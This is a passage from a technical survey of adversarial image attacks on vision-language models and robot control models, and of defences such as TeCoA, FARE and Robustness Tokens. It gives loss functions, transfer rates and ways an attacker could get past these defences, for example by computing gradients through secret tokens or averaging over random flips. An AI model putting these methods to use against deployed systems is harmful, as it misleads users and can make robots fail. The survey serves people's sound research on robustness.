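The researchers suggest that the encoders of large vision-language models become specialised during training, so that their features no longer resemble CLIP's. As evidence, they plotted 100 patch tokens from each of three encoders with t-SNE, and the tokens formed three separate clusters. But tokens could form separate clusters even if attacks transferred perfectly, because two encoders have no common coordinate system. Suppose one encoder represents a dog as (1, 0) and a cat as (0, 1), and a second encoder has the same weights except that it swaps the two output numbers. Their tokens for the same dog would be at right angles, yet any pixel change that turned "dog" into "cat" in one would do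 so in the other.

A direct test would be to run the images altered for Qwen-VL through CLIP and measure how far CLIP's patch tokens move from their clean values. If they hardly move, the attack fails at the encoder, but if they move a lot, LLaVA's language model must be robust to the change.

### Aiming at what the caption describes

Zhang and colleagues also attribute poor transfer to models relying on different parts of an image. They took the 20% of patches most important to each model and divided the number of shared patches by the number that appeared in either set. For LLaVA and CLIP ViT-L/14, the result was 0.112. This is no better than chance, since two random selections would score about 0.111 (4% of all patches shared, out of 36% in either set). LLaVA's patches overlapped more (0.223) with those that CLIP matches to a written description of the image.

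The Grounding-Driven Attack uses this map to determine where it changes the pixels most. Its loss turns the class token and the patch tokens away from their directions for the clean image, with extra weight on the patches that match nouns in the description. With CLIP ViT-L/14 as the source, it produced wrong captions 39.0% of the time on Qwen2.5-VL and 41.2% on InternVL3, compared with 31.4% and 31.6% for VT-Attack. Earlier methods for transfer between vision transformers, such as PNA and TGR, succeeded at most 24.0% of the time on these two models. PNA treats attention weights as constants during backpropagation, and TGR reduces the variance of token gradients.

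The comparison favours the Grounding-Driven Attack, however, because its 8/255 budget is an average over the pixels. Each pixel gets at least 1.6 levels, and the rest of the budget goes to the selected regions. If these covered a fifth of the image evenly, each pixel there could change by

$$1.6+\frac{0.8\times 8}{0.2}=33.6 \text{ levels}$$

The other attacks could not change any pixel by more than eight, so some of the improvement may come from larger changes to the object rather than a better choice of where to make them.

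The attack also produced wrong captions 80.0% of the time on GPT-4o and 81.7% on GPT-5.4 when it used three CLIP encoders as sources and made random changes to the input. With the same additions, VT-Attack reached 64.3% and 63.7%. Low transfer from a single encoder therefore does not show that closed models are safe.

### Attacking robots through their ancestor models

Fine-tuned copies now also control robots. A vision-language-action model takes a camera image and an instruction and outputs the robot's next movement. Developers usually build one by fine-tuning a public vision-language model, called its ancestor. In *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*, Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker who has only the ancestor can make the robot fail.

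The attack uses a visible square that covers 5% of the camera image, at a random position. The same square has to work for every scene and instruction. Its main loss acts on the visual tokens after the projector:

$$L=\frac1N\sum_i\log\frac{e^{R_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{R_{ij}}}+\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_i\cos(z_i,\tilde z_i),\qquad R_{ij}=\frac{\cos(z_i,\tilde z_j)}{\tau}$$

Here $z_i$ and $\tilde z_i$ are the clean and attacked tokens at position $i$, $\tau$ is a constant and $\lambda$ is 2. Lowering the first term makes each clean token less similar to the attacked token at its own position than to those at other positions. This term doesn't change if all the similarities fall by the same amount, so the second term lowers the similarity at each position directly. Both terms cover all 256 tokens, but the square covers the area of only about 13 tokens, so the attack has to spread its effect through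 self-attention.

Pang and colleagues give two reasons for attacking the tokens after the projector. The language model receives these tokens, and the ancestor, Prismatic-7B, joins the features of two encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, before the projector. An attack on the separate encoders could make changes that the projector then removes or weakens. The same problem limits Mei and colleagues' first proposition. Pang and colleagues' experiments don't compare the same loss before and after the projector, so the benefit of attacking after it remains unproven.

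A second loss targets the language model's middle layers, where it suppresses signs of the objects, attributes and spatial relations that matter for the instruction. The table shows how often two robot models completed simulated tasks, in percent:

| Square in the image | OpenVLA | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8 | 93.1 |
| Random noise | 49.0 | 67.6 |
| Attack on visual tokens | 35.5 | 48.1 |
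| Both losses | 33.2 | 46.0 |

Random noise alone causes more than half of the total drop, since it blocks part of the view and may distract the model. The attack adds another 16 points on OpenVLA and 22 on UniVLA. Attacking only the visual tokens causes most of this additional drop. The attacker doesn't need images of the robot's own tasks, since squares trained on a different set of robot videos worked about as well.

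The attack was weaker when the researchers trained the square on a model other than OpenVLA's ancestor. OpenVLA completed 43.8% of the tasks when the source was LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has the same type of language model but different encoders. It completed 48.7% when the source was PaliGemma, so that square was no more effective than random noise. PaliGemma and OpenVLA both use a SigLIP encoder, so sharing one type of encoder was not enough for the attack to transfer.

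The attack failed almost completely on π0.5, a robot model built from PaliGemma. π0.5's success rate was 96.6% without a square, 94.6% with random noise and 93.6% with the combined attack on PaliGemma. Pang and colleagues suggest that π0.5's training changed much of PaliGemma's network, which would fit Pulfer and colleagues' finding that full fine-tuning gave protection. They also suggest that π0.5 smooths out errors because it refines each movement over many steps. They did not separate these explanations. Measuring how far the square moves π0.5's visual tokens would show whether the attack already fails at that stage or only later, when the model generates a movement.

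## Adversarially trained encoders as defence and as attack source

Attacks on an encoder use small pixel changes to move its output a long way, and adversarial training makes this harder. Each training step runs PGD to find pixel changes that harm the current encoder, then adjusts the weights to reduce that harm. TeCoA and FARE fine-tune CLIP this way. A developer can then put the fine-tuned encoder into LLaVA without retraining the projector or the language model.

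### What TeCoA and FARE train

TeCoA uses labelled photographs. Let $\phi(x)$ be CLIP's vector for an image and $t_k$ its text vector for "A photo of" followed by the name of class $k$. For an altered image $\tilde x$ whose correct class is $y$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{TeCoA}}=-\log\frac{e^{\cos(\phi(\tilde x),\,t_y)}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(\phi(\tilde x),\,t_k)}}$$

PGD looks for the $\tilde x$ within the budget that makes this loss as high as possible, and the weight update then lowers it.

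Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, introduced FARE, which needs neither labels nor text. It keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder, $\phi_{\text{orig}}$, and trains the new one to give altered images the vectors that the original gave to the clean ones:

$$L_{\text{FARE}}=\max_{\|\tilde x-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big\|\phi(\tilde x)-\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

The maximisation is essentially the $L_2$ attack that Mei and colleagues used as a baseline.

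The researchers trained both kinds of encoder for two passes through ImageNet, with 10 PGD steps per image and a budget of either 2/255 or 4/255. This took about 0.2% of the computation of CLIP's original training.

FARE changes CLIP's output on clean images much less than TeCoA does. For the versions trained at 4/255, the average squared distance from the original vectors was 47.6 for FARE and 292.7 for TeCoA. Schlarmann and colleagues also prove that if fine-tuning moves an image vector by a distance $d$, its cosine similarity to any text vector changes by at most $2d$ divided by the vector's length. For a vector of length 10, a shift of 1 can change the similarity by at most 0.2. CLIP's classifier should therefore keep working if the shift is small.

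### The training loss covers only the class token

Both losses use CLIP's image vector, which comes from the class token. Schlarmann and colleagues confirm in their appendix that they computed FARE's loss on the class token alone, although they knew that vision-language models use the other tokens. In their early experiments, including all the tokens took more memory and computation and brought no improvement. They publish no scores for this comparison, so it isn't clear whether they tested the all-token loss against an attack on the patch tokens.

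Training still gives the patch tokens some protection, because the class token gets all its information about the image from them and can be stabilised only by limiting the patch-token changes that reach it. But neither loss penalises changes that cancel out when the class token averages over the patch tokens. As in CLIP's original training, the last layer's patch outputs get no training, while those from the earlier layer that LLaVA uses get some.

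Neither loss requires the patch tokens of clean images to stay near their original values. In practice they evidently stay fairly close, because LLaVA still produces good captions with a FARE encoder, even though its projector and language model are unchanged.

Schlarmann and colleagues argue that TeCoA harms vision-language models partly because cosine similarity ignores a vector's length, so training can change the length arbitrarily. That argument can't directly explain LLaVA's results, because LLaVA doesn't receive the class token. A simpler explanation is that TeCoA changes the whole encoder more, including the patch tokens.

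### Robustness against an attacker with the whole model

The following table gives LLaVA-1.5-7B's scores under the white-box ensemble attack, which uses the language model's gradients. The number after each encoder's name is its training budget:

| Encoder | COCO CIDEr, clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | VQAv2 accuracy, clean | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 74.5 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
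| TeCoA, 2/255 | 98.4 | 44.2 | 30.3 | 66.9 | 33.8 | 21.8 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 109.9 | 53.6 | 31.0 | 71.7 | 34.9 | 23.0 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 88.3 | 50.9 | 35.3 | 63.2 | 41.0 | 31.7 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 102.4 | 57.1 | 40.9 | 68.3 | 40.7 | 30.5 |

Training the class token alone gives clear but only partial protection to a system that uses patch tokens. With the FARE encoder trained at 4/255, an attack at the same budget still removes 60% of the caption score. The training also worsens performance on clean images, lowering the caption score by 11% with FARE and 24% with TeCoA. Both encoders make LLaVA worse at identifying which objects are in a picture, and its average F1 score on POPE falls from 84.5 to 76.3 with FARE and to 72.2 with TeCoA.

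The defence works best against targeted attacks. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA output one of six exact texts, such as advice to sell stocks, using 25 images for each text. With 10,000 steps at 4/255, the attack succeeded every time against ordinary CLIP and never against either encoder trained at 4/255.

### VEAttack on three versions of CLIP

Mei and colleagues tested VEAttack on ordinary CLIP and on the TeCoA and FARE encoders trained at 4/255. They built altered images on each encoder and tried them on LLaVA-1.5-7B with each of the three. The attack's budget was 8/255, twice the training budget. The table shows CIDEr scores for COCO captions:

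| Source encoder | LLaVA with ordinary CLIP | LLaVA with TeCoA | LLaVA with FARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 115.5 | 88.3 | 102.4 |
| Ordinary CLIP | 3.7 | 92.2 | 100.4 |
| TeCoA | 22.1 | 25.3 | 25.1 |
| FARE | 38.7 | 54.5 | 48.6 |

Adversarial images built on ordinary CLIP ruin the captions of LLaVA with ordinary CLIP but have almost no effect on LLaVA with TeCoA or FARE. The TeCoA version's score of 92.2 is above its clean score, but the two scores come from different sets of images. Schlarmann and colleagues found the same with white-box attacks at 4/255. LLaVA with FARE scored 105.3 on images built on LLaVA with ordinary CLIP.

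When the attacker builds the images on the encoder that LLaVA uses, LLaVA keeps 47% of its clean caption score with FARE, 29% with TeCoA and 3% with ordinary CLIP. Mei and colleagues report in their text that the average gain over ordinary CLIP is 42.9 points for FARE and 39.3 for TeCoA. For the direct attacks in their table, the gains averaged over LLaVA and OpenFlamingo are only about 39 and 19 points.

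Even the 48.6 for LLaVA with FARE, which comes from attacking FARE directly, overstates FARE's robustness. Images built on TeCoA lower that score to 25.1. OpenFlamingo with FARE scores 36.4 under the direct attack and 22.6 on images built on TeCoA. The white-box ensemble attack also did more damage to LLaVA with FARE than the direct attack, lowering its score to 40.9 with half of VEAttack's budget. VEAttack therefore did not find the most harmful changes available. Its cosine loss may reward changes in FARE's patch tokens that have little effect on the language model, though nobody has tested this.

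The table also shows that an adversarially trained encoder can help an attacker. Images built on TeCoA lower the scores of all three versions of LLaVA to about 25 or below. An attacker who knows that the system uses ordinary CLIP would still do better to attack ordinary CLIP, which lowers the score to 3.7 instead of 22.1. But an attacker who doesn't know which version the system uses would do much better with TeCoA. Schlarmann and colleagues published their encoders, so the attacker doesn't need to train one.

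### Transfer to models with other encoders

The advantage extends to encoders outside this group. Ordinary CLIP is a poor source for most such targets, but TeCoA and FARE do better on all three that Mei and colleagues tried. These attacks used a budget of 16/255, and the scores are again CIDEr on COCO:

| Source encoder | MiniGPT-4 | mPLUG-Owl2 | Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.7 | 132.3 | 138.5 |
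| Ordinary CLIP | 55.2 | 124.9 | 131.2 |
| TeCoA | 11.0 | 96.4 | 102.7 |
| FARE | 8.9 | 88.0 | 101.4 |

Attacks generated on FARE cut MiniGPT-4's caption score by 91%, compared with 43% for attacks generated on ordinary CLIP. The other two models lose only 33% and 27% to the FARE attacks, and their captions remain fairly good even though the perturbation budget may leave visible noise.

An encoder that defends one system better also helps an attacker against others, a relationship Mei and colleagues call a "Möbius band". But robustness alone doesn't determine how good an attack source an encoder is. FARE is more robust than TeCoA to the direct attacks, yet TeCoA is the better source against all three versions of CLIP.

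They also tested transfer in image–text retrieval. The targets were ALBEF, another model that matches images with text, and a version of CLIP with a convolutional encoder. The table gives the percentage of searches in which the correct match did not come first. For each target, the first number is for finding a caption from a photograph and the second for finding a photograph from a caption:

| Attack | Source | ALBEF | Convolutional CLIP | Memory |
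|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGA | Ordinary CLIP | 22.4 / 34.6 | 53.3 / 61.1 | 16.6 GB |
| DRA | Ordinary CLIP | 27.8 / 42.8 | 64.9 / 69.5 | 16.7 GB |
| VEAttack | Ordinary CLIP | 16.6 / 32.2 | 44.1 / 53.6 | 6.8 GB |
| VEAttack | FARE | 35.4 / 48.8 | 55.2 / 63.1 | 10.5 GB |

Replacing ordinary CLIP with FARE as the source encoder improves VEAttack on every measure. VEAttack then beats SGA and DRA, two attacks designed for transfer in retrieval, when the target is ALBEF, but DRA is still stronger against convolutional CLIP.

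The FARE source may also be a larger network. VEAttack's memory use rises from 6.8 to 10.5 gigabytes with FARE, and adversarial training shouldn't cause this because it changes an encoder's weights but not its size. If the FARE network is larger, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training. SGA and DRA might also improve with FARE as their source, but Mei and colleagues did not try this.

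### Why attacks on robust encoders transfer

According to Mei and colleagues, ordinary CLIP has weaknesses of its own, which an attack can exploit with changes that have little effect on other encoders. FARE's training removes many of these weaknesses, so an attack on FARE must disturb features that carry the meaning of the image, which also harms encoders that use similar features. The pixel budget is the same in both cases, so any difference in the size of the change is in the features.

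To support this, they drew heatmaps of how far each patch token moved from its clean value over 100 attack steps. Images built on ordinary CLIP hardly moved FARE's tokens at any point, which is good evidence that the attack fails inside the encoder, before the language model is involved. Images built on FARE moved ordinary CLIP's tokens a long way early in the attack.

The heatmaps support the rest of the explanation less well. They don't include FARE's own tokens during an attack on FARE, so they can't show that the attack had to change FARE's features more. They also show that ordinary CLIP's tokens moved further for adversarial images built on FARE than for those built on CLIP. Yet the images built on FARE did less damage, leaving a caption score of 38.7 compared with 3.7, so the distance a token moves can't determine the damage. VEAttack's loss rewards a change in direction, and an attack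 built directly on CLIP may turn its tokens further while moving them a shorter distance.

### PA-Attack on TeCoA and FARE

The prototype and attention weights in PA-Attack also help against adversarially trained encoders. The supplement to *PA-Attack* gives scores for both attacks, but not the budget or the version of each encoder. The clean scores below are Schlarmann and colleagues' figures for LLaVA-1.5-7B with the versions trained at 4/255:

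| Test | Encoder | No attack | VEAttack | PA-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | TeCoA | 88.3 | 43.9 | 25.8 |
| COCO | FARE | 102.4 | 51.1 | 47.5 |
| Flickr30k | TeCoA | 48.6 | 24.2 | 15.1 |
| Flickr30k | FARE | 61.6 | 34.1 | 30.7 |
| TextVQA | TeCoA | 20.7 | 16.5 | 10.6 |
| TextVQA | FARE | 27.6 | 22.2 | 14.1 |

PA-Attack is stronger than VEAttack in all six comparisons. The difference is large for TeCoA's captions but only three or four points for FARE's, where chance or PA-Attack's extra steps could explain it. The result for FARE is clearer on TextVQA. If the clean scores apply, VEAttack removes about a fifth of the accuracy with either encoder, while PA-Attack removes about half.

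Caption scores are far from zero with these encoders, which makes them better than ordinary CLIP for comparing the strength of attacks. The results also mean that a defence that withstands VEAttack may fail against a stronger attack on the same tokens.

### Later ways to protect CLIP

Several later defence papers build on TeCoA and FARE or use them for comparison. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) proposes a counterattack on the altered image at test time. It also describes PMG-AFT, which extends TeCoA's loss with two terms guided by the original CLIP. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) follows TeCoA's training procedure and uses TeCoA and FARE as baselines. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares its method with TeCoA, FARE and five newer methods.

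All three works evaluate zero-shot classification, which in CLIP uses only the class token, so better scores don't establish that the patch tokens are more stable. Running VEAttack or PA-Attack on LLaVA with each of these encoders would be a more relevant test for vision-language models.

### Robustness Tokens

A defence can also include the patch tokens in its training loss. Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy (2025), in *Robustness Tokens*, do this without changing the encoder's weights. They add ten learned tokens to the input sequence, where the image's own tokens can attend to them. If $r$ stands for the added tokens and $f$ for the encoder's output patch and class tokens, training maximises

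$$\cos\big(f([r,x]),\,f(x)\big)+\cos\big(f([r,\tilde x]),\,f(x)\big)$$

The first term keeps the output for clean images unchanged. The second moves the output for an attacked image $\tilde x$ back towards the clean output. Training changes only $r$, which has 3,840 numbers for the smallest DINOv2 model, and leaves the model's 21 million weights fixed.

The researchers trained such tokens for eight DINOv2 models, four sizes each with and without registers, using 1,600 ImageNet images per model. They made the training attacks by lowering the cosine similarity of the original encoder's features, much as the Task-Agnostic Attack does, and kept them at 40 decibels or better.

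The table covers the four models without registers. Each cell gives the score without and then with Robustness Tokens. The attacks here used the loss of the task itself, ImageNet classification or segmentation on ADE20K:

| DINOv2 size | Classification, clean | Classification, attacked | Segmentation, clean | Segmentation, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 80.0 / 78.5 | 0.0 / 31.9 | 41.0 / 40.6 | 2.8 / 24.6 |
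| Base | 83.4 / 83.1 | 0.0 / 50.0 | 45.1 / 45.0 | 3.1 / 23.4 |
| Large | 85.5 / 84.2 | 0.3 / 62.9 | 45.1 / 45.5 | 4.5 / 21.2 |
| Giant | 85.2 / 85.6 | 0.3 / 63.1 | 46.6 / 47.2 | 4.7 / 23.3 |

The tokens restore much of the accuracy lost to attacks and reduce accuracy on clean images only slightly. They also help against AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks not used in the training, raising the large model's accuracy from 1.8% to 60.1%.

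Against the feature attack, the tokens raise the cosine similarity between clean and attacked outputs from about 0.1 or less to around 0.9. Pulfer and colleagues do not report classification or segmentation scores for the attacked images, so the benefit against an attack on patch tokens is less certain than the similarity suggests.

The main weakness of these tests is that the attacker never has the Robustness Tokens. The researchers call the attacks white-box because the attacker knows the original encoder and its training data, but in effect they built the attacks on one model and tried them on a modified copy. FARE also looks almost invulnerable to attacks built on ordinary CLIP, yet it loses half its caption score when attacked directly. Robustness Tokens might fail in the same way if an attacker included them in the input and computed gradients through the whole sequence.

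The defence therefore depends on keeping the tokens secret. Pulfer and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train similar tokens, since training takes fewer than 200 steps. They point out that a defender can vary the number of tokens and the layers that receive them, but they leave it to future research to determine how much an attacker could infer.

Large vision transformers contain a few extremely large internal values. In one example image, an attack made these values much smaller in DINOv2 and OpenCLIP. The added tokens brought them back to normal in DINOv2 but seemed to push them even higher in OpenCLIP. In DeiT-III, the attack increased the largest value. The tokens also help small models that don't have such large values, so restoring these values can't fully explain why the tokens work.

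### Flipping and resizing the image

A developer can also change the image before the encoder processes it. Resizing and flipping weaken the Task-Agnostic Attack, though Pulfer and colleagues don't report by how much. On clean PascalVOC images, they found that a horizontal flip lowered DINOv2 ViT-S's classification accuracy only from 96.3% to 95.9% and its segmentation score from 81.4 to 81.3. Shrinking the image to 98 × 98 pixels, which leaves 49 patches, lowered the scores to 88.5% and 61.3.

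If a horizontal flip does defeat the attack, it offers a defence with almost no overhead against an attacker who doesn't expect it. But an attacker who knows that the system always flips its input can run PGD on the flipped image. Random transformations are harder to anticipate, and Malik and colleagues tested them successfully, but against an attacker who did not know which ones the system used. An attacker who does know can average the gradient over many random flips and sizes, much as Li and colleagues optimised CIRA over shifted copies. A defence based on transformations needs to withstand that kind of attack before a developer can rely on it.
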